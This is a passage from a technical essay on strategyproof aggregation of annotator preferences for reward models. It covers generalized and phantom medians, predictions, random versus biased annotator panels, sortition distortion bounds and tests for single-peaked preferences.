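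For evenly spaced phantoms, G(x) = x. Both expressions become x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4, so the worst-case mean squared error is 1/16. No generalized median can do better, because at x = 1/2 the two expressions are (1 − G)/2 and G/2, which add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more.

On the scale from 0 to 100, these limits are errors of 50 points for the median and 25 for evenly spaced phantoms. For the users at 20 and 80, a large panel with evenly spaced phantoms would give an outcome of 60, which is 4 points from the mean, while the median would be 24 points from it. The error of an honest panel's mean would shrink to zero as the panel grows. The 25-point error is therefore due to strategyproofness, and a developer can't remove it by hiring more annotators.

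A developer has some freedom in placing the phantoms, because the limit of 1/16 holds as long as G(x) stays between 1 − 1/(4x) and 1/(4(1 − x)). Half of the phantoms must be at or below the middle of the scale, but up to a quarter can be at 0, which would suit a developer who wanted to lean towards caution.

Evenly spaced phantoms do worse than the median for some populations. If users' peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 40, a large panel's median is 20, which is also the mean, but evenly spaced phantoms give about 28.6 because most of them are above everyone's peak. Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two rules on normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1. The evenly spaced phantoms had the lower error for most combinations of mean and standard deviation, and did best when the standard deviation was large. The median is therefore the better choice if a developer expects broad agreement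 among users, and evenly spaced phantoms are better if the developer expects polarisation.

### Using what the developer already knows

Developers often know something about their users before they recruit a panel, perhaps from surveys or usage logs. *Strategic Facility Location via Predictions* (Chen, Gravin and Im, 2024) gives the similar example of a city that uses its data on residents to find a likely site for a new office. A developer can use this knowledge to place the phantoms, and annotators still can't gain by lying.

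But the phantoms must not depend on the current reports. If the developer put four phantoms at the mean of the five reports, the outcome would be that mean, and annotators could manipulate it as before. Basing the phantoms on an earlier panel's reports carries a similar risk if the same people serve on both panels, since they could lie the first time to influence the second outcome.

In *Facility Location Problem with Aleatory Agents*, Auricchio and Zhang (2024) study a facility that serves some people who report their positions and others who don't. The others are drawn at random from a distribution, and the designer knows some of its quantiles. The objective is to minimize the reporters' total distance to the facility plus the expected total distance of everyone else. Their rule adds one phantom for each person who doesn't report and places the phantoms at evenly spaced quantiles of the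 distribution. For six such people, the quantiles are 1/12, 3/12, 5/12, 7/12, 9/12 and 11/12.

Suppose those six come from the population with 40% at 20 and 60% at 80. Two phantoms are then at 20 and four at 80. With the reports 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, the median of all eleven numbers is 70. This outcome has the lowest expected total distance for the eleven people, and Auricchio and Zhang proved that the rule is optimal for every distribution and every set of reports. If the designer knows only the distribution's median and puts every phantom there, the approximation ratio is at most 3. (With no information at all, the bound grows with the number of people who don't report.)

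These guarantees assume that the quantiles are right. With 1,000 unobserved users instead of six, the outcome always lies between the 49.75th and 50.25th percentiles of the distribution the developer supplied, whatever the five annotators report. That is sensible if the distribution is accurate, because five more opinions should hardly matter. But if the developer believes all users are at 80 when they are really at 20, the outcome will be 80 even if all five annotators report 20. Using fewer phantoms than reports avoids this, since a unanimous panel can then override the developer's guess.

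Research on *mechanisms with predictions* studies what a designer gains from a good prediction and loses from a bad one. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) gives the designer a prediction of the best location. A rule's *consistency* is its approximation ratio when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness* is the ratio it guarantees for any prediction.

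For maximum cost on a line, they put n − 1 phantoms at the prediction, which makes the prediction the default, just as the four phantoms at 50 made 50 the default earlier. The best location is always between the lowest and highest reports, so the rule adopts a correct prediction and its consistency is 1. Its robustness is 2, as for any generalized median with n − 1 phantoms. For the five annotators, a correct prediction of 50 gives a maximum cost of 40. A prediction of 60 gives 50, and a prediction of 85 gives 75, which is less than twice the optimum.

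Total distance is different. The median already minimises the reporters' total distance on a line, so a prediction can't improve on it for them and can make it worse. Suppose there are c phantoms at the prediction for every report, with c below 1. The phantoms can hold the outcome at a wrong prediction if a share (1 − c)/2 of the reports are there too, even when everyone else agrees on another point. The ratio can then reach

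(1 + c) / (1 − c).

It is 3 at c = 0.5 and 9 at c = 0.8. A developer would accept this risk only to benefit users outside the panel, and Agrawal and colleagues' guarantees don't cover those users.

A wrong guess also makes the result worse when the target is the users' mean. The table applies R(G) to a developer who has a large random panel and guesses that the mean is 80 on the scale from 0 to 100. In the middle column, 40% of users are at 20 and 60% are at 80, so the true mean is 56.

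| Where the phantoms are | Error for the 40/60 population | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end (the median) | 24 | 50 |
| Evenly spaced | 4 | 25 |
| Half at 80, half evenly spaced | 24 | 48 |
| All at 80 | 24 | 80 |

If every phantom is at 80, a few users above 80 are enough to keep the outcome at 80, even if everyone else is at 0. Mixing phantoms at the guessed value with evenly spaced ones removes much of this risk, but the worst case is still nearly twice as bad as with evenly spaced phantoms alone.

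Other objectives also force a trade-off. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025) studies the ratio between the best-off and worst-off people's utilities, and shows that a phantom rule with a robustness of 3 can't have a consistency better than 1.5. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2026) also considers predictions of each person's location, assuming that more than half of them are almost exactly right. A developer might make such predictions from annotators' past choices, but that would restore the annotators' incentive to lie in those choices.

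Knowledge of users can also help when annotators compare outputs or answer other questions instead of reporting a number. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020), in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, designed truthful estimators of a mean for this case. Given the distributions that people's values came from, they could efficiently compute the best estimator for squared error, and this knowledge gave a significant advantage in experiments.

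### Why cost ratios don't become reward ratios

Facility location bounds usually limit a ratio of costs, while developers train systems to maximise reward. Defining reward as 1 minus cost changes the ratio, so the bound does not carry over directly. For example, suppose the average cost to users is 0.2 under a rule's outcome and 0.1 under the best outcome. The cost ratio is 2, but the rewards are 0.8 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.89.

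The same cost ratio is compatible with almost any reward ratio:

| Rule's cost | Best cost | Cost ratio | Reward ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

A guarantee that a rule at most doubles the cost therefore doesn't usefully limit the share of reward it loses. The absolute difference, however, is the same whether the developer measures costs or rewards.

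When a reward model is learned from comparisons, the data also can't determine the ratio of two rewards, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 have a ratio of 0.89. Adding 1 to both raises the ratio to 0.95, and subtracting 0.8 from both lowers it to zero, but the difference stays at 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues define both measures, but they use the difference as their main one and require the best achievable welfare to be positive when they bound the ratio.

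This difference is the *additive regret*, the amount by which an outcome's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. It is also the better measure when the lowest possible cost can be close to zero. In the earlier case, where every user's peak was at 80 and the panel's median was 30, the cost ratio had no finite value, but the regret is 50 points. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (Menon and Larson, 2019) uses regret for a similar reason. In its model, people know only an interval that contains their peak, and the cost ratio is always unbounded in the worst case.

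Their results also cover annotators who are unsure of their own peaks. Suppose each annotator can place their peak only within an interval of width at most δ, and reports so as to minimise their own worst-case regret. A deterministic rule can then keep the worst-case regret in average distance within 3δ/4 of the lowest achievable, which is 15 points if the intervals are up to 20 points wide. If people must instead have a report that is best wherever in the interval their peak turns out to be, Menon and Larson proved that no rule improves on always choosing the same location, so there is no comparable guarantee.

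Regret bounds need a bounded scale, since on an unbounded line the users could be any distance from the outcome. The developer also has to know what one unit of regret means, because regret, unlike a ratio of distances, changes with the unit of measurement. Bradley-Terry scores give the unit a meaning for each person, since a difference of 0.1 between two answers means that the person picks the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time.

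## Choosing the panel: what its median guarantees for everyone else

The median's ratios so far cover only the people who report, which for a reward model means the k annotators on the panel. A panel of five annotators drawn at random from all n users gives a useful guarantee for all of those users. A panel chosen in some unknown way gives almost no guarantee, and recruiting more people from a biased pool can make the worst case worse.

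We assume that k is odd, that the annotators are also users, and that they report their true peaks, since they can't gain by misreporting under the median rule. We derived the bounds for outcomes on a line ourselves, except where we name a source.

### A panel with no known link to the users

Let m be the panel's median and o the best outcome for the users, and suppose o is a distance D above m. Let h = (k + 1)/2, the smallest majority of the panel.

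1. At least h annotators have peaks at or below m. Each of them is closer to m than to o by D.
2. Each of the other n − h users is further from m than from o by at most D.
3. The total distance at m therefore exceeds the total at o by at most (n − h)D − hD, which is (n − 2h)D.
4. The h annotators are each at least D from o, so the total distance at o is at least hD.

Dividing the third line by the fourth shows that the median's ratio is at most 1 + (n − 2h)/h, or

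2n/(k + 1) − 1.

The ratio can reach this value whenever some users are off the panel. Suppose five of 1,000 users are annotators, with three annotators at 0 and everyone else at 100. The panel's median is 0, which is 100 points from 997 users. An outcome of 100 would be 100 points from only three users, so the ratio of total distances is 997/3, or about 332.

Other rules can't do much better. Suppose all five annotators report 0. If the other 995 users are also at 0, the lowest possible cost is zero, so any outcome except 0 has an infinite ratio. A rule with a finite ratio must therefore choose 0. But if the other users are at 100, choosing 0 gives a ratio of 995/5 = 199. In general, every deterministic rule that sees only the panel has a ratio of at least (n − k)/k when n is at least 2k. The argument doesn't use strategyproofness, so the bound also holds for rules that people can manipulate.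 It holds for lotteries over outcomes too, since any chance of missing 0 makes the ratio infinite in the first case.

With 200 annotators and 200 million users, this lower bound is about a million. No rule for combining reports can get below it, so the developer needs to know something about how the panel relates to the users.

Maximum cost behaves differently. The median's ratio of 2 depends only on its position between the lowest and highest peaks. The panel's median always lies between the users' lowest and highest peaks, because annotators are users, so its ratio is at most 2 for any panel. (The bound can fail if the annotators are outside contractors whose peaks lie beyond those of every user.)

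More sophisticated rules lose their advantage when some users are not on the panel. If the whole panel is at 0 and one other user is at 100, the Left-Right-Middle lottery returns 0, which is 100 points from that user, while an outcome of 50 would leave nobody more than 50 points away. The lottery's ratio rises from 3/2 to 2, and the midpoint rule's rises from 1 to 2. Choosing the panel at random barely helps, because five people drawn from a million will almost certainly miss a single extreme user. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off user may do better to choose the midpoint of the scale, since 50 is never more than 50 points from anyone.

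### A random panel

Drawing the panel at random makes a large difference to social cost. In the earlier example, 40% of users are at 20 and 60% are at 80. The best outcome is 80, at an average distance of 24. A panel of five random users has a majority from the 40% with probability 0.317. Then its median is 20 and the average distance is 36. The expected average distance is therefore 0.683 × 24 + 0.317 × 36 = 27.8, or 1.16 times the optimum.

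To find the worst population, we cut the line in two at a threshold. We can calculate the distance between a user and the outcome by integrating over the thresholds that separate them. At each threshold, we write p for the share of users on the less populated side.

- If the outcome is on the majority's side, the threshold separates it from a share p of users.
- If the outcome is on the minority's side, the threshold separates it from a share 1 − p.

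The users' median is on the majority's side of every threshold. The panel's median is on the minority's side only when at least (k + 1)/2 annotators are. In a large population, each annotator comes from the minority with probability p, independently of the others. If Bin(k, p) is the number of annotators from the minority, the threshold's expected contribution is

p + P(Bin(k, p) ≥ (k + 1)/2) × (1 − 2p),

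compared with p at the optimum. The ratio for this threshold is therefore

1 + P(Bin(k, p) ≥ (k + 1)/2) × (1 − 2p)/p.

The ratio for the whole population is a weighted average of the ratios at its thresholds, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If everyone is at one of two points, p is the same at every threshold between them. Two-point populations are therefore the worst case, and we only need to find the p that gives the largest ratio.

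| Annotators | Worst ratio of expected to optimal cost | Minority share that produces it | Largest expected extra distance (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Close to 0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 23% | 8.7 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 30% | 7.1 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 33% | 6.1 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 41% | 3.6 |
| 101 | 1.04 | 46% | 1.7 |

The last column gives the additive regret in average distance. It is calculated the same way but without dividing by p, and its worst case occurs at a somewhat different minority share. The numbers don't depend on the number of users, as long as users far outnumber annotators. Most of the improvement comes from the first few annotators.

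Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022) proved a version of this result for large samples in *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms*. The median of a random sample remains strategyproof, and a sample of order 1/ε² gives an expected ratio of 1 + ε as the number of users grows without limit. Halving the excess over 1 therefore takes about four times as many annotators. Their proof depends on the outcome's rank among the users' peaks, which matters more than its distance from their median. If the outcome is at the users' 40th percentile, its total distance from their peaks is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the minimum, even if the median is at the other end of the scale.

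These ratios are averages over possible panels, but a developer usually recruits one panel and trains one reward model. In the worst case for five annotators, the panel picks the best outcome 84% of the time and the minority's position, which is 2.4 times as bad, 16% of the time. If 30% of users are in the minority, the chance that they get a majority of the seats is about 16% with five annotators and under 3% with 21. A developer who worries about recruiting an unrepresentative panel therefore benefits more from a larger one than the average ratios suggest.

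### A biased pool

Developers usually draw annotators from a pool, such as the contractors registered with a vendor, rather than at random from their users. Let the *over-representation factor*, w, be a number such that no group's share of the pool exceeds w times its share of the users. If w is 2, a group that makes up 10% of users makes up at most 20% of the pool.

The argument about thresholds still works. A minority with a share p of the users can now have a share of up to wp in the pool, so wp (or 1, if wp is larger) replaces p inside the binomial probability. The users themselves haven't changed, so p stays the same elsewhere in the formula:

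1 + P(Bin(k, wp) ≥ (k + 1)/2) × (1 − 2p)/p.

| Annotators | Worst ratio, w = 1.5 | Worst ratio, w = 2 | Largest expected extra distance, w = 2 (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 27 |
| 7 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 28 |
| 21 | 1.51 | 2.12 | 33 |
| 101 | 1.62 | 2.40 | 40 |
| No limit | 2 | 3 | 50 |

With w = 2, the ratio is lowest for five to seven annotators, then rises back towards 3 as the panel grows. If slightly more than a quarter of users hold some position, they can make up slightly more than half of the pool. A small panel drawn from this pool often has a majority from the other side by chance, but a very large one almost never does, so it almost always adopts a position that nearly three quarters of users reject. For general w, the ratio approaches 2w − 1 as the panel grows. Measured by extra distance instead, the worst case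 for w = 2 gets worse each time the panel grows.

A larger panel can also do worse in ordinary cases. Suppose the 40% of users at 20 make up 60% of the pool. The ratio of expected to optimal cost then rises from 1.30 with one annotator to 1.34 with five and 1.49 with 101.

These are worst cases, and a biased pool can be harmless. If the pool over-represents the majority, the panel's median is more likely to be right than a random sample's, but a developer who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't rely on this. When w is above about 1.11, five random users give a better worst-case ratio than even an unlimited number of annotators from a biased pool.

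Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the annotators are representative. Their bound on lost welfare has one term that shrinks as the number of annotators grows and another that shrinks as each annotator compares more outputs. Neither term accounts for differences between annotators and users, so with a biased pool both could fall to zero while the users' loss remained large.

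The draws also need to be independent, even when every user has the same chance of selection. Suppose a vendor picks one country at random, with probability equal to its share of users, and fills all five seats from there. Then w is 1, but if people in each country agree with one another, the five annotators are no better than one, and the worst ratio is 2, compared with 1.22 for five independent draws.

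### How annotators differ from users

OpenAI published some details about the annotators for its early systems. Among 21 who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT annotators were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, adds that 75% of them were under 35 and 90% had a degree. It found no comparable information for GPT-4 or later work.

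The number of people hired can also overstate the effective size of the panel. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a system to answer questions by searching the web, hired 56 contractors, but the five most active provided about half of the data. If a developer fits one reward model to all the comparisons, each of these five has far more influence than most of the others. Taking the median of one peak per person would remove that imbalance, though the less active contractors' peaks would be harder to estimate.

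The users are also changing, so a panel that matched them in 2022 would probably not match them now. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gap had narrowed greatly, and growth was faster in lower-income countries.

A developer can use such figures to put an upper bound on w only by assuming that annotators of a given age have the same range of views as users of that age. Then no opinion can be over-represented by more than the most over-represented age group. According to Quartz, users under 26 made up 46% of the data in OpenAI's 2025 usage study. If that reflects their share of users, people under 35 are at least 46% of users, so an annotator pool with 75% under 35 over-represents them by a factor of at most about 1.6. The factor could be much larger for nationality.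 If 2% of users were Filipino, a pool that was 22% Filipino would over-represent them by a factor of 11, and the worst ratio for a panel of five would be about 12.5.

Even the developer knows only roughly who its users are. OpenAI bases its September 2026 age figures on users who chose to state their age. It doesn't collect gender but estimates how many users have typically feminine or masculine names.

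Some screening also selects annotators for their opinions. *Decoding Alignment* notes that OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors partly by how well they agreed with its researchers on sensitive content and rankings. Such screening can remove careless workers, but it can also remove people who understand the task and disagree with the developer. Matching the panel to users by age or nationality would not correct for this exclusion.

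*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the right panel depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to reproduce the designers' own judgments, the panel should be expected to resemble the designers. If they have authority of their own, they resemble a "mini-legislature" and should be a suitably random sample of the community. The guarantees for a random panel apply only to the second role. A developer who uses annotators in the first role has decided what to aim for without asking the users, and the distance between the chosen reward model and users' peaks measures the consequences of that decision.

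### Whether the differences matter

An unrepresentative pool does no harm if the traits that distinguish annotators from users are unrelated to their peaks. The evidence on whether they are related is mixed and seems to depend on the task.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in conversation. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. For a general chatbot, age looks like the first trait to match between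 the panel and the users.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each participant chose between responses written to express different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. In all five countries, most people were near the middle of both value dimensions on average, but substantial numbers were clearly on each side. Much of the disagreement was therefore within countries, so a developer can't capture it by recruiting a few people from each.

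Two other studies found more agreement. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people of different ages, genders and political views ranked models by persuasiveness in almost the same order. The match was weakest among people over 70, but only 58 of them took part. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the US and the UK, chose between possible actions in everyday situations. The demographic groups recorded favoured a given trait at similar rates.

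These results are reassuring for the tasks they cover, but groups can have similar averages while their members differ widely. A pool can match the users on every recorded trait and still over-represent unusually cautious people if they are more likely to sign up for annotation work. None of the four studies measured peaks on a scale like the one from refusal to full answer. A developer would have to measure them in a separate random sample of users, which could also serve as the panel.

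A representative panel can still give misleading reports if it sees too narrow a range of outputs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model generated four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. If every answer shown to annotators is between 60 and 100 on the refusal scale, someone with a peak at 10 can only keep choosing the answer nearest 60, so the developer can't distinguish them from someone whose peak is 60.

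### Correcting the panel

A developer with a biased pool can choose the panel more carefully or give some reports more weight. But a varied panel isn't necessarily representative. Suppose 80% of users are at 20 and 5% are at each of 40, 60, 70 and 90. A panel with one person from each position has a median of 60, which is 35 away from users on average, while an outcome of 20 would be only 9 away. Varied panels are useful for discovering which positions exist, but their median can be far from what most users want.

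If the developer knows each group's share of the users, it can fill each seat by drawing a group with probability equal to its share, then drawing a random member of that group from the pool. If the annotators in each group resemble the users in that group, this brings w back to 1, and the bounds for a random panel apply.

The alternative is to keep the panel and weight the reports. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applied this to models that detect offensive language. The models did worse when they learned from unrepresentative annotators, and duplicating the judgments of under-represented groups improved the accuracy of the models' predicted probabilities without any new annotation. The paper recommends finding out which traits affect people's judgments, collecting those traits from annotators, and matching them to population data. Petrova and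 colleagues also weight their results, using census figures. For a reward model, the weights should match the system's users, who may differ a lot from the general population.

A weighted median picks the point at which half of the total weight lies on each side. It is still strategyproof if the weights don't depend on the reported peaks. But on a small panel, weighting can change the outcome abruptly. Suppose the annotators at 10, 20 and 30 are under 35 and those at 70 and 90 are older, while 60% of users are older. Weighting the panel to match the users gives each younger annotator 13.3% of the weight and each older one 30%. The three younger annotators have 40% in total, so the weighted median is 70 instead of 30. Two people then determine where the outcome falls, and the developer can't tell whether they are typical of older users. Annotators might also misstate their age to get more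 weight, and the median's strategyproofness doesn't prevent this.

### Outcomes that don't lie on a line

Researchers who study *sortition*, the random selection of panels such as citizens' assemblies, have similar results for more general spaces. They measure a panel by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the expected social cost of its decision to the lowest possible social cost for the population. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) covers n people and m candidate outcomes in any *metric space*, where distances are symmetric and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A developer's candidates might be m reward models it has already trained.

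In their model, whoever selects the panel knows where every person is but not where the outcomes are. Even so, a fixed panel can't guarantee a distortion below 5 − 12k/(n + 2k), which is 4.94 for a panel of five out of 1,000 people. To show this, they put everyone at distance 2 from everyone else. One outcome is just under 3 from the panel members and just under 5 from the other people. A second outcome is 3 from the panel members and 1 from the other people. The panel narrowly prefers the first outcome, which is almost five times worse for everyone outside the panel.

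If everyone is equally likely to be on the panel, the distortion is at most 3 − 2k/n. The proof compares the panel's choice with the best outcome for the population.

1. The panel's choice is at least as good for the panel as the population's best outcome. The gap between the two outcomes is therefore at most twice the panel's average distance from the best outcome.
2. Each person off the panel loses at most that gap.
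3. When everyone has an equal chance of selection, the panel's average distance from the best outcome equals the population's, on average over possible panels.
4. The n − k people off the panel therefore lose at most 2(n − k)/n times the lowest possible social cost in expectation, and the panel loses nothing overall.

For a single random annotator, this bound is close to 3. The bound on the line was 2, but it assumed that the developer could choose any position. Suppose 90% of users are at 0 and 10% are just above 50. If every position is available, one random annotator gives a ratio of 1.8. If the only trained models are at 0 and 100, an annotator just above 50 chooses 100, and the ratio rises to 2.8.

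With a limited number of candidates, larger random panels do much better. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters proved that, with m candidates, a uniformly random panel of order ε⁻² ln(m/ε) members has a distortion of at most 1 + ε. The panel size doesn't depend on the size of the population and grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For a distortion of 1.1, their proof uses about 12,000 panel members with 10 candidates and about 17,700 with 1,000. On the line, 21 annotators were enough for 1.09. The constants in the general proof are probably far from the smallest possible, but they also show that the dependence on ln m is unavoidable.

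*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on the number of outcomes. The panel size instead grows with the number of dimensions, t, in proportion to (t/ε²) log(1/ε). The paper also shows that, in any metric space, 21 random annotators are enough for a 95% chance that the panel's choice is no further from the best outcome than four times the average user's distance from it. On a line, nine are enough, because at most a quarter of users can be further away than that, and the chance that five or more of nine random annotators come from this quarter is just under 5%.

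A developer could also use many small panels. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) finds that panels of size k can achieve a distortion of 1 + O(1/k), so each can be much smaller than a single panel with the same guarantee. But the total number of participants needed for a distortion close to 1 is about the same, because it still grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

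A uniformly random panel can still turn out badly by chance. In an example from Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, k people agree with one another and disagree with everyone else. If these k form the panel, the ratio is at least (n − k)/k, the same as the lower bound for a panel with no known link to the users. They show that Fair Greedy Capture prevents this. The method grows circles around everyone at the same rate until one contains about n/k people, puts a random person from that circle on the panel, sets the rest of that circle aside, and repeats. Every large group of similar people therefore gets a seat. Each person still has the same chance of selection, and for panels of three or more, no panel the method can select has a ratio above 127. With one or two members, the ratio can grow in proportion to the population.

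A ceiling of 127 is too high to be useful by itself, but the method did well on real data. The paper's tests used data on 32,561 people from a 1994 US survey and 2,498 from a 2018 Austrian one, with panels of up to about 50. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 for both Fair Greedy Capture and uniform selection, and Fair Greedy Capture was consistently better for panels of three or more. Uniform selection still produced occasional bad panels in the US data, where about 8% of people had identical recorded traits and sometimes got too few seats. The tests used traits such as sex, race and education to estimate the distances between people, and used other people in the survey as the candidate outcomes. They therefore show that the method represents demographic groups well. It would represent opinions about refusals equally well only if people with similar traits held similar opinions, and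 the developer would need those traits for all of its users, or at least a large sample.

These general results of Caragiannis, Micha and Peters all assume an honest panel that picks the outcome with the lowest total distance to its own members. On a line, the median meets this assumption because it minimizes that distance and is strategyproof. Brustle and colleagues object that in other spaces a panel of strategic members may reach only an approximately optimal decision. They proved a result that allows for such decisions when dividing a budget between projects, if small changes in the division have small effects on people. If the panel's decision is within a factor of ρ of optimal for its members, then in expectation it is within a factor of ρ of optimal for the population, plus a small error that shrinks as the panel grows. For problems of that kind, a developer could use a strategyproof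 rule that is only approximately optimal for the panel and still get a guarantee for the users, provided that it draws the panel at random from them.

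## Testing whether annotators' preferences are single-peaked

Drawing the panel at random makes it resemble the users, but the median's guarantees also require single-peaked preferences. Without them, an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the median can be the option that most people rank last. A developer can test whether preferences are single-peaked if several annotators have ranked the same outputs.

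### What goes wrong

Suppose a system can respond to a risky medical question in only three ways: refuse, hedge or answer fully. Three annotators rank these options as follows:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Hedge | Answer fully |
| Ben | Hedge | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Cleo | Answer fully | Refuse | Hedge |

With the options in the order refuse, hedge, answer fully, the median of the three peaks is hedge, which Cleo likes least. If Cleo reports refuse instead, two of the three reports are refuse, so the median moves to refuse. Cleo prefers that to hedge and so benefits from misreporting.

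Ana and Ben still can't gain by lying, because their preferences are single-peaked and the proof that the median is strategyproof applies to each person separately. On the scale from 0 to 100, other people's reports also limit what someone like Cleo can achieve. If the annotator at 90 thinks 30 is the most dangerous position, they can report 0 and move the median of our five annotators from 30 to 20, but no further.

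The median can be a bad choice even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. Suppose 40% of users most want a refusal, 40% most want a full answer, and both groups rank hedging last. The other 20% like hedging best. The median is then hedging, which 80% of users rank last. It would lose a majority vote against either of the other options by 80 to 20, which can't happen to the median when preferences are single-peaked.

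### When people dislike the middle

A compromise can lose what is good about both extremes, as the vague half-answer about a dosage does. Similarly, someone who asks an AI agent to rewrite a program in another language might accept a complete conversion or an untouched program, but have no use for a half-converted one.

Political questions can have the same structure. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank responses to contested prompts and rate criteria for a good response. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the response take a clear, one-sided stance. On average, participants wanted the system to avoid this. But someone who did want a clear stance might prefer either an argument for the policy or an argument against it to a balanced summary.

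The options may also differ in ways unrelated to the scale. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) gives the example of voters who care about candidates' likeability as well as their political positions. If the hedged answers that annotators see are also the longest, someone who favours moderate caution may rank them last because of their length.

### Tests on ranked outputs

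If the developer has already fixed an order, it can check each annotator separately. An annotator passes the test described in *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) if their top choice, top two, top three and so on each form an unbroken stretch of the order. Cleo fails because her top two are refuse and answer fully, and hedge lies between them.

All three rankings in the table are single-peaked if the options are instead ordered hedge, refuse, answer fully. The median is then refuse, which also beats each of the other options in a majority vote.

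But suppose Ben's second choice were a full answer and his last choice a refusal. Each of the three options would then be somebody's last choice, and no order would make everyone's preferences single-peaked. A person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, because they prefer it to at least one of the options at the ends. So none of these three options could go in the middle.

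This test works for any three outputs within a longer ranking. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) uses it to show that preferences are not single-peaked in an election where voters rank three of the candidates in the orders C, D, E; E, C, D; and D, E, C.

A developer shouldn't use the same rankings both to choose the order and to find the median, because an annotator could then gain by misreporting. The rankings in the table are single-peaked on the order hedge, refuse, answer fully, and the median on that order is refuse. If Ben falsely ranks refuse last, no order makes all the rankings single-peaked, and a developer who then goes back to the natural order gets hedge, Ben's favourite. The order should come from other people's rankings or be fixed before anyone reports.

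Two annotators are enough to produce a different violation when there are four options. Add the option of referring the person to a pharmacist, and suppose the rankings are:

- refuse, refer, hedge, answer fully
- answer fully, refer, hedge, refuse

These annotators rank refuse, hedge and answer fully in opposite orders, so hedge must lie between the other two. The person who most wants a refusal likes options less the further they are past hedge toward a full answer. That person prefers refer to hedge, so refer must be on the refusal side of hedge. The other person also prefers refer to hedge, so by the same reasoning refer must be on the full-answer side. Refer can't be on both sides, so no ordering of the options makes both rankings single-peaked.

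Preferences are not single-peaked if two people rank three options in opposite orders and both prefer some fourth option to the middle one of the three. Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that a set of strict rankings is single-peaked on some order exactly when it contains neither this pattern nor three options that are each ranked last among the three by someone. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies their definition to metrics that rank AI models. With only four outputs, a developer can also try all 12 orders, counting an order and its reverse as one.

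A *majority cycle* is an easier symptom to spot. If Ben ranks refuse last, a majority prefers refuse to hedge, hedge to a full answer, and a full answer to refuse. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* notes that this can't happen when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same order. A cycle also prevents a reward model from matching the majority on every pair, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves. In this example, refuse would have to score higher than hedge, hedge higher than a full answer, and a full answer higher than refuse.

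A panel whose majority preferences contain no cycles may not be single-peaked. If a third annotator joins the two above and ranks the options refer, hedge, refuse, answer fully, the majority preferences match that ranking, but the panel still isn't single-peaked on any order.

Checking only for majority cycles would miss most random panels that are not single-peaked. When five people rank four outputs at random, a majority cycle appears about 21% of the time. For any given order of the outputs, only 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked, so the probability that all five people's rankings are single-peaked is (1/3)⁵, or 1/243. There are 12 orders to try, so the chance that at least one works is at most 12/243, or about 5%. At least 95% of random panels therefore fail the full test.

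### Measuring how close a group comes

Exact single-peakedness is too strict a standard for a large group, since a few people like Cleo can violate it. Researchers instead measure how close the data is to single-peaked by counting the people or options they would have to remove, or the swaps of neighbouring options that each ranking would need. Cleo's ranking needs one swap, of refuse and hedge. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) gives a fast way to count these swaps.

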